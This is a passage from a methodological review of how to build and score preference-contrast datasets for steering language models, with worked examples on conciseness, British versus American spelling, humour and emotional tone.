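It is hard to know how reliable differences this small are. Gao and Das report 27 p-values for the votes and the five-word task, comparing the combined prompt with two plain examples. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one found if the two prompts were equally good. All 27 lie between 0.018 and 0.049, under the customary limit of 0.05. Gao and Das don't name the statistical test or mention any correction for running it 27 times. The strictest common correction would lower the limit to about 0.002, which none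 of the results would meet. That correction is too severe here, because the comparisons overlap and the combined prompt came out ahead in all of them, but it does suggest that the individual results are fragile.

The paper reports no p-values for the constructed contrasts. On the StackExchange votes, GPT-4's gain of 0.006 had a p-value of 0.047. The gain of 0.009 on funny answers might pass the same test if that set were as large and its scores no more variable, but the paper reports neither the set's size nor the spread of its scores. The concise result for the chat models needs less caution, because gains of 0.03 to 0.04 appeared with both models and both sources of bad examples, and embedding similarity also rose.

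### What the scores leave out

Another advantage of conciseness is that BERTScore partly measures it. If the reference is the 16-word rice answer and the model writes the 44-word one, phrases such as "under the tap" and "once it has finished cooking" have no close match in the reference. They lower precision, so cutting them raises the score. Counting words would have been a more direct test.

British spelling hardly affects the score. Suppose three of an answer's 100 tokens have a distinct British spelling, and BERTScore rates pairs like "flavor" and "flavour" as 0.9 similar. Correcting all three would raise precision and recall by only 0.003, yet GPT-4's score rose by 0.022. Most of that rise probably came from other changes, such as vocabulary, length or layout. Some may have been British too ("courgette" for "zucchini"), but the score doesn't distinguish those from the rest. A program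 could have counted British and American spellings as easily as it checked for the five words.

BERTScore was designed to measure meaning, so ideally it would ignore spelling, but similar measures don't reliably separate meaning from dialect. *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* (Sun, Sellam and colleagues, 2023) tested five of them, though not BERTScore itself, on small edits to American sentences. One edit introduced a feature of Indian English without changing the meaning, such as replacing "as recently as April" with "recently only in April". The other changed the meaning, as in "as recently as May". The measures rated the Indian English version as closer to the original in only 46% to 53% of cases, which is no better than guessing. *DiaLLM* (2026) instead used native or near-native speakers, who compared British, Indian and Australian English outputs without knowing which model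 had written them.

Two equally funny answers about sticky rice can share almost no words, so adding a good joke may not bring an answer closer to the reference. This may be why the funny contrast has the lowest scores and a small gain. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the method failed to make GPT-4 funnier.

A single similarity score also mixes style with content. According to *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025), researchers who rewrite text in a new style usually measure style strength, content preservation and fluency separately. BERTScore and embedding similarity are commonly used to measure content preservation. Pauli and colleagues tested both on 500 rewritten sentences, some with a strong change of style and the content intact, others with a milder change of style and a factual error. People rated how well each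 sentence preserved the original content. The correlation with these ratings was 0.11 for BERTScore, 0.01 for embedding similarity and 0.82 for a large language model used as a judge.

Most of those comparisons were between a rewrite and its original, whereas Gao and Das compared new answers with a reference already in the target style. An answer should score higher for matching the reference's style, but also for giving the same cooking advice, so a funny answer with bad advice could score as well as a serious answer with good advice.

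ChatGPT wrote both the examples and the references, so a model that picks up ChatGPT's habits from the examples, such as a typical opening or a way of laying out steps, will score higher even if the attribute hasn't changed. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) showed how large such an effect can be when constructed training data and the scoring method for Korean dialects use the same word list. Here, the shared authorship can easily inflate the gain over a prompt with no examples. It is less likely to explain the gain over two plain examples, because ChatGPT wrote those too.

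### What the paper does not report

The 500 samples are votes, and the five-word task used 500 questions, but Gao and Das don't give the size of the three constructed sets. They also don't give the instructions ChatGPT received, or say whether it wrote each pair from scratch or rewrote one answer in two styles. Rewriting would tend to keep the cooking advice the same. If the answers were written from scratch, the funny one might recommend rinsing the rice and the serious one might recommend more water, so the pair would differ in more than humour.

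The paper reports no check that the funny answers were funny, that the British ones used British spelling throughout, or that both answers in a pair gave equally good advice. The results table labels the bad examples from these sets "human", although ChatGPT wrote them.

Since the planted attribute was known, the study could easily have included a count of how often the model's analysis named it. An analysis that said "the preferred answer is shorter" would count as finding the preference for concise answers, but one that said "the preferred answer is more helpful" would not. The study could also have included a prompt that just says "answer concisely" or "use British spelling", which would have shown how much of the possible improvement the examples and analysis achieved.

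The funny result is the hardest to interpret because the pairs were unchecked. If ChatGPT's funny answers tended to be longer than its serious ones, GPT-4 could have moved closer to the references by writing longer answers, without being any funnier.

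## Choosing an attribute and a way to score it

Gao and Das scored all three of their attributes by similarity to a reference answer. The score partly reflected length, barely reflected spelling and had no clear link to humour. Dataset builders can avoid this problem by choosing the attribute and its measure together, before writing any answers. A good measure changes when, and only when, the attribute changes. Word counts come close to this for length and word lists partly achieve it for regional English, but scoring humour depends on somebody's judgement.

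### Length

A program that counts the words in an answer gets the same number every time. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) uses simple rules like this one because a judge's mistakes can look like the model's.

Counts for individual answers also show failures that an average hides. For *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, a study of American and British English, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) asked ten language models to answer questions in exactly 50 words. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, GPT-4o averaged 50 words and Mistral-Small averaged 51, but GPT-4o's answers ranged from 46 to 57 words and Mistral-Small's from 13 to 318.

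A target of 50 words works in an instruction, but no fixed word count makes an answer concise, because explaining how to make puff pastry takes more words than explaining how to boil an egg. In a contrast dataset, both answers address the same question, so the builder can compare their lengths directly. The concise rice answer has 16 words, which is 36% of the detailed answer's 44.

A shorter answer may also say less. "Rinse it first" has three words, but it leaves out the low heat and the ten minutes of rest. Dividing the number of words by the number of instructions doesn't fix this, because the 16-word answer uses about five words per instruction and "Rinse it first" uses three. The incomplete answer still looks better.

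A safer procedure is to list the necessary points before anyone writes the answers, reject any answer that omits one, and then count the words in the rest. Both original rice answers cover all three points and pass, while "Rinse it first" covers only one and fails. But a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether "don't let it boil hard" covers the point about low heat, so scoring conciseness also takes some judgement when it means saying the same thing in fewer words.

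### Regional English

A program can score spelling with a list of word pairs such as "color" and "colour". It finds the words in an answer that appear on the list, which are its *marked words*, and calculates:

British share = British forms / (British forms + American forms)

Take this invented passage:

> Rinse the rice until the water has lost its colour, then add a litre of fresh water. If the center is still wet, turn off the hob and cover the pan with a tea towel. The flavour improves as it rests.

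The marked words are "colour", "litre", "center" and "flavour". Three are British and one is American, so the British share is 75%. The other 37 words don't affect the score.

Neither of the original rice answers contains a marked spelling, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers have only British forms, 10 have only American forms and 60 have no marked words. The average British share depends on how the researcher treats those 60:

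- Leaving them out gives 75%.
- Counting them as 0% British gives 30%.
- Counting them as half British gives 60%.

Leaving out answers without marked words is the most defensible choice, because they are not evidence either way. The researcher should also report how many answers the score is based on, in this case 40. Otherwise, a method could seem to improve just by producing fewer marked words. Two methods may also produce marked words on different questions, so a fair comparison uses only the questions where both produced them.

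The problem is common in real data. Nayeem and Rafiei searched BeaverTails, a public dataset of safety feedback, for the words in their 1,813 American–British pairs. They found 242,377 matches in 300,567 entries, so at least 19% of the entries had no marked word, and the share is higher if any entry had more than one match. A dataset builder can choose questions that call for marked words, such as questions about colours or liquid measures, but the wording may then reveal which spelling is wanted. When Nayeem and Rafiei tested models, they removed every question that contained a word from their list.

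Word lists also contain mistakes. In *On the Effects of Regional Spelling Conventions in Retrieval Models*, Chari, MacAvaney and Ounis (2023) used a software package to convert search queries from British to American spelling. It changed "what is the main gases of mars" to "gasses", although Americans normally write "gases" too. Other words distinguish British from American English only in some contexts. Nayeem and Rafiei dropped the pair "mail" and "post" from their count for one dataset of summaries, because "post" often meant something published online.

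Even British writers don't score 100% for British spelling. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* used a list of 1,706 pairs of British and American spellings and compared every two listed words that occurred in the same stretch of text. In the British National Corpus, a collection of British writing and speech, both words had British spellings in 65% of cases, both had American spellings in 15%, and one had each in 21%. About 75% of the individual words had British spellings, the same share as in the invented passage.

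Some of the disagreements came from writers who combined "-ize" with British spellings such as "-our". Oxford University Press prefers "-ize", so whoever builds the dataset has to decide whether "organize" counts as American. If it does, a method must avoid "-ize" entirely to score 100% for British spelling, which many British writers don't do.

### Spelling, vocabulary and grammar

The spelling list did not include "hob" and "tea towel", which an American would probably call a burner and a dish towel. With them included, the passage would have five British forms out of six, or 83%. Grammar also differs, as in "the team are winning" and "at the weekend", where Americans write "the team is winning" and "on the weekend".

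These layers can change separately. A find-and-replace program could turn every "color" into "colour" and leave "on the weekend" unchanged. Its output would score 100% for British spelling, which is correct if spelling is the attribute. If the attribute is British English, Nayeem and Rafiei's word list covers only part of it. The list has 1,538 spelling pairs and only 275 vocabulary pairs, all of them single words.

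They therefore also built a measure called DiAlign, which looks at phrases of two to five words. It uses the frequency of each phrase in American books and in British books, and works as follows:

1. Take the logarithm, to base 2, of the ratio between the two frequencies. A phrase eight times as common in British books gets 3.
2. Multiply by a weight, which is the difference between the frequencies divided by their sum. For a ratio of eight to one, the weight is 7/9. If the phrase contains a word from the list, multiply by a further 1.5.
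3. Add the result to the British total or the American total, depending on where the phrase is more common.
4. Divide each total by the sum of both.

Suppose "at the weekend" is eight times as common in British books and another phrase is twice as common in American ones. Ignoring the extra factor for listed words, the first adds 3 × 7/9, or 2.33, to the British total, and the second adds 1 × 1/3, or 0.33, to the American total. The British share is 2.33 / 2.67, or about 88%.

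DiAlign almost always gives a score, because most phrases are at least slightly more common in either American or British English. But it also counts phrases that are more common in American books because of what Americans write about. The program reduces this problem a little by removing phrases that contain names of people, places or organisations. In a test on 1,500 short news passages, it distinguished HuffPost's US news from the BBC's news about England 93% of the time. The two outlets also differ in subject and house style, so the test doesn't show how much of that accuracy comes from regional English.

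### American English as the starting point

One pole of this attribute starts out more common than the other. Nayeem and Rafiei measured this imbalance in training data, in the probabilities that models give to words, and in finished answers.

They found more American than British forms in all six collections of initial training text they examined. The American share of spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of novels. For vocabulary, it ranged from 61% to 75%. American forms were also more common in all 21 datasets they examined that are used to turn a trained model into a chatbot, making up 76% of the marked words overall. They made up 79% in HH-RLHF, the collection of human comparisons that Wu used. A reward model trained on such data is exposed to far more American than British spelling, regardless of which its voters preferred.

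To test the models, Nayeem and Rafiei compared sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". They kept only the pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens, so that how a model splits up words couldn't explain the result. They tested five base models and a further-trained version of each. All ten gave the British sentence a lower probability in essentially every pair, and the gap was wider after further training in all five cases.

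For the finished answers, they gave another ten models 300 search questions and 300 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They asked each question once with an instruction to answer in "English" and once with an instruction to answer in "British English (en-GB)". DiAlign then classified every answer as American or British. These are the percentages classified as American for four of the models:

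| Model | Search questions, "English" | Search questions, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

StableLM-2, a small model from a British company, hardly responded to the request. The larger models clearly responded to it but still produced many answers that DiAlign classified as American. Some of those answers may have had British spelling throughout, since a few phrases more common in American books can outweigh the spelling. All four models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may follow the instruction better.

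Because of this imbalance, researchers should compare a steering result with the model's score without steering. With GPT-4o and search questions, that score is 79% when the target is American and 21% when it is British. A method that raises the British score from 21% to 55% changes more answers than one that raises the American score from 79% to 95%, although its final score is much lower.

One British example may not be enough to overcome a model's default preference for American spelling. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* tested T5, an older Google model, on lists of words. After an American spelling, T5 gave the American form of the next word with two spellings a probability of 86%. After a British spelling, it gave the British form only 61%. Putting ten neutral words in between reduced this to 52%.

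### Humour

A word list can't show whether an answer is funny, so someone has to judge it. Most readers will agree on whether an answer contains a joke, but they may disagree on whether the joke is good, as the conflicting votes on flippant jokes in Movva and colleagues' datasets suggest. A dataset builder can avoid deciding which jokes are good by planting a preference for answers that contain jokes and asking the judge only whether a joke is present. But then a method that adds the same bad pun to every answer would get a perfect score.

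Emotional tone raises a similar difficulty, and researchers have tested how well people agree on it. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered a version of Llama 3 towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They calculated a steering vector for each emotion from labelled Reddit comments and applied it at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, but the stronger settings often ruined the text.

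The model wrote texts for 19 prompts, one of which asked it to comment on a customer's review of a business. Diallo and colleagues recruited 227 people and excluded 37 who failed a test of recognising emotions in text or appeared to rush, which left ten people for each prompt. Each person read 48 texts and rated each one from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for how easy it was to understand.

The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is near 1 when the differences between ratings come mostly from the texts and near 0 when they come mostly from the raters or from chance. For every emotion except surprise, it was between 0.24 and 0.43 for a single rater and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the average of ten raters. Surprise reached only 0.28 even with ten raters, but steering hardly changed how surprised the texts sounded, so there was little difference between texts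 for the raters to detect.

If humour behaves like these emotions, one person's rating is a poor measure of it and the average of ten is much better. Averages, like vote totals, still hide differences in taste. A joke that half the readers rate 7 and half rate 0 averages 3.5, so a humour dataset should keep the individual ratings too.

### Automatic judges of tone

Having ten readers rate each answer is expensive, so Diallo and colleagues also scored the texts with a small language model trained to recognise emotions. At each steering strength, they compared the model's average score for the target emotion with the average human rating. The correlation was at least 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise. The paper's abstract presents the mean of the six, 0.776, as agreement on text quality, but the results section calculates it from emotional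 intensity.

Each of these correlations compares only eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength. A high value shows that the classifier can detect whether stronger steering produces more fear on average, but not that it can identify the more fearful of two answers, which checking a preference pair requires.

The results for anger show that classifier scores can mislead even when the correlation is fairly high. As steering towards anger grew stronger, the average human rating of anger rose from 0.9 to 3.1 out of 7. The classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. A researcher who used only the classifier might conclude that the anger vector mainly produced disgust.

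People also noticed changes that the classifier missed. They found more sadness in the texts meant to be angry or fearful, while the classifier's scores for non-target emotions stayed level or fell for most target emotions. Similarly, a judge asked only how funny an answer is may miss that it has also become rude or sarcastic. Rating several related qualities, as Diallo and colleagues' participants did, makes such changes visible.

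### One score for the whole answer

Steering can make an answer funnier but useless, so researchers usually score three things: how strongly the answer shows the target attribute, whether it addresses the question, and whether it is fluent. *AxBench* reports that one overall rating from an LLM judge didn't work because the judge usually overlooked a missing attribute if the answer followed the instruction. Fluency needs its own score because a model can produce fragments that relate to both the attribute and the question but make no sense, such as "sticky rice ha ha pan joke".

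Xu and colleagues combine SteerEval's three ratings, each from 0 to 4, with a *harmonic mean*:

H = 3 / (1/attribute + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any score is 0, the formula divides by zero, so the usual convention is to set H to 0. The table compares the harmonic mean with an ordinary average for invented answers.

| Answer | Attribute | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
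|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good in every respect | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Very funny, in broken English | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Funny fragments | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Clear and helpful, barely funny | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The ordinary average gives the same score to the good answer and the one in broken English, so a method could damage fluency and make up for it by overdoing the jokes. The harmonic mean prevents this because a low score lowers it more than a high score raises it. But it gives 2.0 to both the funny answer in broken English and the clear answer that is barely funny, so a reader needs the three separate scores to tell which one a method produced.

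A combined score that includes relevance and fluency can rank methods differently from the attribute score alone. In SteerEval's test of broad sentiments, such as enthusiasm, on Gemma-2-9B, a trained steering vector scored 3.27 for the attribute, while a prompt with three example pairs scored 2.97. On Xu and colleagues' combined score, the vector got 3.21 and the prompt got 3.35.

The score also depends on whether the researcher calculates the harmonic mean before or after averaging over answers. Suppose a method writes two answers, which are scored for humor, relevance and fluency. The first scores 4, 4 and 0, and the second scores 0, 4 and 4, so both have a harmonic mean of 0. If the researcher first averages each quality over the two answers, the scores become 2, 4 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 2.4, although neither answer is both funny and readable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*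 (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calculating the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging.

Relevance and fluency scores can also conflict with the attribute. A judge may call "Rinse. Low heat. Rest ten minutes." less than fluent, even though a cook with wet hands wants an answer that short. A joke that strays from the topic of rice may lose points for relevance. Detailed answers are more likely to hit an experiment's length limit and stop mid-sentence, so *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) instructs its fluency judge to ignore where an answer stops. This is fair to the model, but a missing final instruction then doesn't lower the fluency score, so another measure has to detect it.

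That paper also reports each target's best combined score across several steering strengths. Picking the best strength on the test questions gives a method several chances to score well, which makes it look better than it would in use. Xu and colleagues chose the strength using separate questions.

### Changes nobody asked for

Three scores for an answer measure only the damage visible in that answer. Yang and colleagues also test the steered model on general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. They subtract the steered model's result on each test from the unsteered model's result on the same questions, so a positive difference means that steering made the model worse. This can show, for instance, that a vector meant to add jokes has also made the model worse at arithmetic.

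Unwanted changes in style need a different measure. Chang and colleagues described a text by four numbers between 0 and 1, one each for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request to rewrite the text is then a movement from one point to another in a four-dimensional space. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between the point the user wanted and the point the model reached. It has two parts:

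- *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. It covers changing too little or too much.
- *Orthogonality* is the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved. It covers side effects.

Suppose a rice recipe has a length of 0.5 and a formality of 0.5, and the user wants a length of 0.2 with the same formality. The model returns a text with a length of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3. The length is wrong by 0.1 and the formality by 0.2, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33. Length and formality both fell by 0.2, so the text moved a distance of 0.28, and orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.71. A score for length alone would show that the model made two thirds of the requested change, but not that it changed formality just as much.

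Chang and colleagues tested models on 2,048 requests, each based on one of 64 texts. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality, 0.718, which is almost exactly the value in the rice example. Its typical rewrite therefore moved about as far sideways as in the requested direction. However, each request asked for three changes and left only one property to stay the same. Some of the sideways movement therefore came from making the requested changes in the wrong proportions, which most people wouldn't call a side effect.

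When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal as well. Its median steering error was also lower when reading difficulty and formality had to move in the same direction (0.404) than when they had to move in opposite directions (0.535). A contrast dataset that always pairs difficult writing with formal writing would not expose this weakness.

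Measuring only side effects can reward a model for leaving the text unchanged. In an experiment with only reading difficulty and formality, Llama 3.1 8B returned the original text for 135 of 1,024 requests, which guarantees no side effects. Chang and colleagues then trained the model further. When they penalised only side effects, average orthogonality fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but miscalibration rose from 0.99 to 1.46. An unchanged text has a miscalibration of 1, so the trained model did worse on the requested change than if it had left every text alone. When they penalised the whole steering error, miscalibration fell to 0.29, orthogonality stayed about the same at 0.160, and the model stopped copying the original text.

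These measures detect only the changes they were designed to count. A shortened recipe might tell the cook to rest the rice for two minutes instead of ten and still have exactly the requested length, formality, vocabulary and reading difficulty.

| Attribute or quality | Measure | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Word count, or the ratio between the two answers' word counts | Rewards leaving things out; averages hide wide variation |
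| Completeness | Share of the points on a prepared list that the answer includes | Someone must write the list and judge loose paraphrases |
| British or American spelling | British share of marked words | Undefined when there are no marked words; faulty or ambiguous pairs; British writers use "-ize" too |
| British or American vocabulary and grammar | Word list, or phrase frequencies in American and British books | Short word lists; phrase frequencies also reflect subject matter |
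| Humour | Average rating from about ten readers, or an LLM judge compared with readers | Tastes differ; judges may reward any joke, good or bad |
| Emotional tone | Reader ratings or a trained classifier | Single readers agree poorly; a classifier may confuse related emotions |
| Relevance and fluency | LLM judge, with a separate score for each | May penalise terse answers and digressive jokes |
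| Whole answer | Harmonic mean of attribute, relevance and fluency, calculated for each answer | Doesn't show which of the three was low |
| Unrequested changes in style | Orthogonality, reported together with miscalibration | Covers only the properties counted; alone, it rewards copying |

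## Writing the pairs and assigning the preferences

Once a dataset builder has chosen an attribute and a way to measure it, the remaining work usually goes in this order:

1. Collect questions.
2. Remove wording that hints at the attribute.
3. Write an answer at each pole, keeping the meaning the same.
4. Discard the pairs that went wrong.
5. Decide which answers each simulated user prefers.
6. Set some questions aside for testing.

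SteerEval is a useful case to follow, because Xu and colleagues published the prompts they gave to a language model for the writing steps.

### Questions that leave room for the attribute

The builder can copy questions from a public forum, as Gao and Das did, sample them from an existing collection, or have a language model write them. Forum questions come from real people, but many don't suit the attribute being tested. For example, "What is 2 + 2?" is hard to answer in detail, and a request for a sorting algorithm rarely calls for humor. SteerEval covers 72 attributes, from enthusiasm to the use of a particular string of characters, so Xu and colleagues had a model write questions to suit each one.

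They asked the model for 120 questions per attribute and told it to avoid arithmetic, programming and extreme events such as winning the lottery. At most a fifth of the questions could describe a situation and ask for a reaction. Without this limit, a set about gratitude might be mostly variations on "A colleague helped you. What do you say?" The finished dataset has 105 questions per attribute (70 for training, 5 for tuning and 30 for testing), or 7,560 in all.

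Questions written to suit an attribute tend to hint at it. "How did you achieve such great success?" encourages a proud answer from any model, so a method meant to add pride could get credit for the question's effect. For length or spelling, deleting hints such as "briefly" or "colour" is enough.

Xu and colleagues went further by having the model rewrite each question to invite a related but different attribute. For example, the question about success becomes one about the mentors and teammates who helped, which invites gratitude. An unsteered model should then rarely sound proud, so any pride in the steered answers is easier to attribute to the steering method.

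The drawback is that the question and the target attribute now conflict. In one example from their prompts, a request for a wild story about a space wizard becomes a request for astronauts' launch safety procedures. The sample answer at the creative pole suggests AI companions that predict danger by analysing dreams, which is imaginative but would not help someone who wanted the procedures.

### Three ways to write a pair

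| Method | What the writer does | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Separate generation | Writes each pole from scratch | Attributes that affect content, such as cheap or expensive restaurants |
| Rewriting | Writes one answer, then changes its style | Length and formality |
| Minimal editing | Changes as few words as possible | Spelling and single expressions |

Generating the two answers in a pair separately produces strong contrasts. For *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write answers for users at opposite ends of a preference, such as luxury or budget dining. In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2025) gave two models a rubric for a style and asked for answers that would score either low or extremely high on it. A third model then scored the answers out of 100. The low answers averaged 14 for one model and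 23 for the other, and the high ones averaged 96 and 98. Answers written without the rubric averaged 80 and 71, so using them as the low answers would have produced a weaker contrast.

Two answers written from scratch may also give different advice. The concise rice answer might recommend rinsing while the detailed one recommends a heavier pan. Over hundreds of questions, these differences mostly cancel out, but some correlate with the style being tested. If detailed answers usually contain safety warnings, a method can learn to detect warnings instead of detail.

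Rewriting keeps more of the content, since both answers come from one text. The builder tells a model to change only the attribute, but models usually change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos as well, whatever it was rewriting. They also had answers from HH-RLHF rewritten to the opposite sentiment and back. A reward model's scores did not return to their original distribution, as they should have if only the sentiment had changed.

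One remedy for unintended changes in a rewrite is to rewrite twice and compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Suppose a reward model gives a detailed answer with typos a score of 2.0. GPT-4o shortens the answer and fixes the typos, and the score rises to 3.5. GPT-4o then expands the short version, and this detailed, typo-free answer scores 2.5. The original and the first rewrite differ by 1.5 points, but 0.5 of that comes from fixing the typos. The two rewrites differ by 1.0, which is the effect of length alone.

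Reber and colleagues developed this method to measure how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute, but a dataset builder can use the same two rewrites as a pair. Their proof that the errors cancel assumes the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, because models tend to drop points when they shorten a text and add points when they expand one. Shortening first helps a little, because the expanded version can then contain only the points left in the short version, unless the model invents new ones.

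A rewrite can also change too little. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o turned a negative film review positive by replacing "worst movie" with "best movie", but left the reviewer's rating of 2 unchanged.

Minimal editing increases this risk. Xu and colleagues told their model to keep each answer under 100 tokens and to give both the same sentence structure, changing only the words that carry the attribute. This works very well for spelling, where a program can replace "colour" with "color" without changing anything else. For other attributes, changing a few words can change the meaning substantially. In the prompt's example for pride, the writer led the project in one answer and the team led it in the other. Both can't be true of the same project, so a method could learn who gets the credit instead of how proud the answer sounds.

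Minimal editing is impossible for length, because a 16-word answer can't share most of its words with a 44-word one. PhillipsLab (2025), a research group at the University of Utah, still calls its 994 concise and verbose pairs "minimal pairs". *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* defines the term here as two answers to one prompt that differ along a single axis of behaviour while the meaning stays fixed. A builder who borrows the term should say whether the small difference is in meaning or in wording.

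The conciseness set also has optional neutral variants of medium length. Researchers can use them to test whether a method that separates concise from detailed answers places medium-length ones in between. In PhillipsLab's companion set, the positive and negative answers are meant to contain the same facts. This is harder to achieve than when varying length, because a negative answer about a restaurant usually needs something to complain about.

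The result depends on which model writes the pairs, whichever method the builder uses. Eldagla and colleagues had two models write contrasting answers for six attributes from identical prompts. They used a reward model to convert the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers), then represented each attribute by a direction, the difference between the average embeddings at its two poles. Directions from two halves of one model's pairs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, but the average between the two models was only 0.67.

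For repetition, the cosine between the two models' directions was −0.25, so they pointed somewhat opposite ways, although both sets of answers looked correct on inspection. A "concise" direction from a single writer therefore partly reflects that writer's own way of being concise. Eldagla and colleagues recommend either naming the model and using it throughout, or averaging over several.

### Discarding bad pairs

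Xu and colleagues first kept only the attributes that every reviewer accepted as plausible and clear. They then had the model produce more material than they needed and used a program to remove anything in the wrong format. Annotators practised on about a fifth of the data, then two of them checked each item independently, and the group settled disagreements.

To estimate the dataset's quality, human annotators marked a random 20% of the pairs as valid or invalid, and 94.1% passed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82. If the other 80% is similar, roughly 450 of the 7,560 pairs are invalid.

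How much faulty pairs matter depends on the fault. Anderson and colleagues deliberately damaged datasets of 1,000 pairs about behaviours such as power-seeking, not style. They calculated steering vectors from 800 of the pairs and tested the vectors on the other 200. Steering mostly held up when 10% or 20% of the pairs were damaged, but could get much worse when more were.

Replacing answers with random characters did the least harm. Swapping the poles did more, because a steering vector is the average difference between the two poles, and a swapped pair contributes its difference with the opposite sign. If a fraction p of the pairs is swapped at random, the vector shrinks to about 1 − 2p of the length it would have without swaps, which is 60% when a fifth of the pairs are swapped and 20% when two fifths are. The direction hardly changes, so a researcher can undo most of the damage by tuning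 the steering strength.

The most harmful faults were pairs that consistently showed some other behaviour, because they turned the vector in a new direction. In a conciseness dataset, 100 swapped pairs would probably do less harm than 100 pairs in which the concise answer is also rude. A reviewer who checks only that the answer labelled concise is shorter would catch the swapped pairs but miss the rude answers.

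### Labels from rules and from prompted personas

After writing the pairs, the builder has to decide who prefers which answer. The simplest method is to label every pair by a fixed rule, such as "always prefer the concise answer", which is free and never wrong.

Gallego used each pair twice. He first placed a short instruction describing one style before the question and marked the answer in that style as preferred. He then put the opposite instruction before the same question and reversed the label. Each answer is therefore preferred once and rejected once, so a model that ignores the instruction and always picks the better-written answer is right exactly half the time. A model can still learn other shortcuts, such as matching the instruction to the layout if all the unconventional answers also happen to lack paragraph breaks.

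A prompted persona is more flexible, because the builder doesn't have to reduce a taste to a rule. *PRISM-X* (2026) gave GPT-4o the profile of a real participant in PRISM, including demographics, a description of the participant's values and the instructions they had written for a chatbot. In one version, GPT-4o ranked four conversations the participant had already had with different models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the same four models and ranked those. The first version is easier and allows a direct comparison with the participant's ranking. The second is closer to how someone would use a simulated user in practice, when there are no human conversations to rank.

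If the prompt only describes a person, the model has to infer that person's preference, so the builder doesn't know the right label in advance. Knowing the label was the main reason for constructing the data. A longer profile may not help, since detailed personas did not systematically improve the simulated preferences in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026). A prompt that states the preference, such as "You prefer concise answers", is safer because the builder can count how often the model's choices follow it.

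Repeating the question reduces random variation in a model's choices. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) had Qwen-3-32B vote 32 times on each pair, took the majority as the label and removed ties. On average, about 29 of the 32 votes agreed with the majority on helpfulness and 28 on summaries. As the paper points out, this agreement doesn't show that the labels match human preferences. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would also vote the same way every time.

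### Crossing two attributes and planting a utility

A rule about one attribute can't represent a user who likes two things to different degrees. The builder instead gives each answer a *utility*, a score calculated from the answer's attributes and the user's weight for each. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' utilities into the probability that the user prefers the first, and a random draw with that probability decides each vote.

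Suppose an invented user gives an answer 1.0 for being concise and 0.5 for using British spelling. A *crossed* dataset has an answer for every combination of traits, so the question "How much water do I need for pasta?" would have four answers.

| | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | "Use one litre per 100 grams." Utility: 1.5 | "Use one liter per 100 grams." Utility: 1.0 |
| Detailed | "For every 100 grams of dried pasta that you plan to cook, fill the pan with one litre of water." Utility: 0.5 | The same sentence with "liter". Utility: 0 |

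Every answer except the rice answers contains exactly one marked word. If the detailed answers contained three marked words and the concise ones only one, the detailed answers would be more strongly British or American than the concise ones.

With 200 questions, the dataset has 800 answers. Four answers make six pairs, so there are 1,200 pairs. The user chooses as follows:

| Choice | Utility gap | Probability |
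|---|---|---|
| Concise British over detailed American | 1.5 | 82% |
| Concise over detailed, with the same spelling | 1.0 | 73% |
| British over American, with the same length | 0.5 | 62% |
| Concise American over detailed British | 0.5 | 62% |

The last row distinguishes this user from one with the weights reversed. Both would choose the concise British answer over the detailed American one 82% of the time. Over 200 questions, however, this user picks the concise American answer over the detailed British one about 124 times, while the user with reversed weights does so about 76 times. Each count typically varies by only about 7 by chance.

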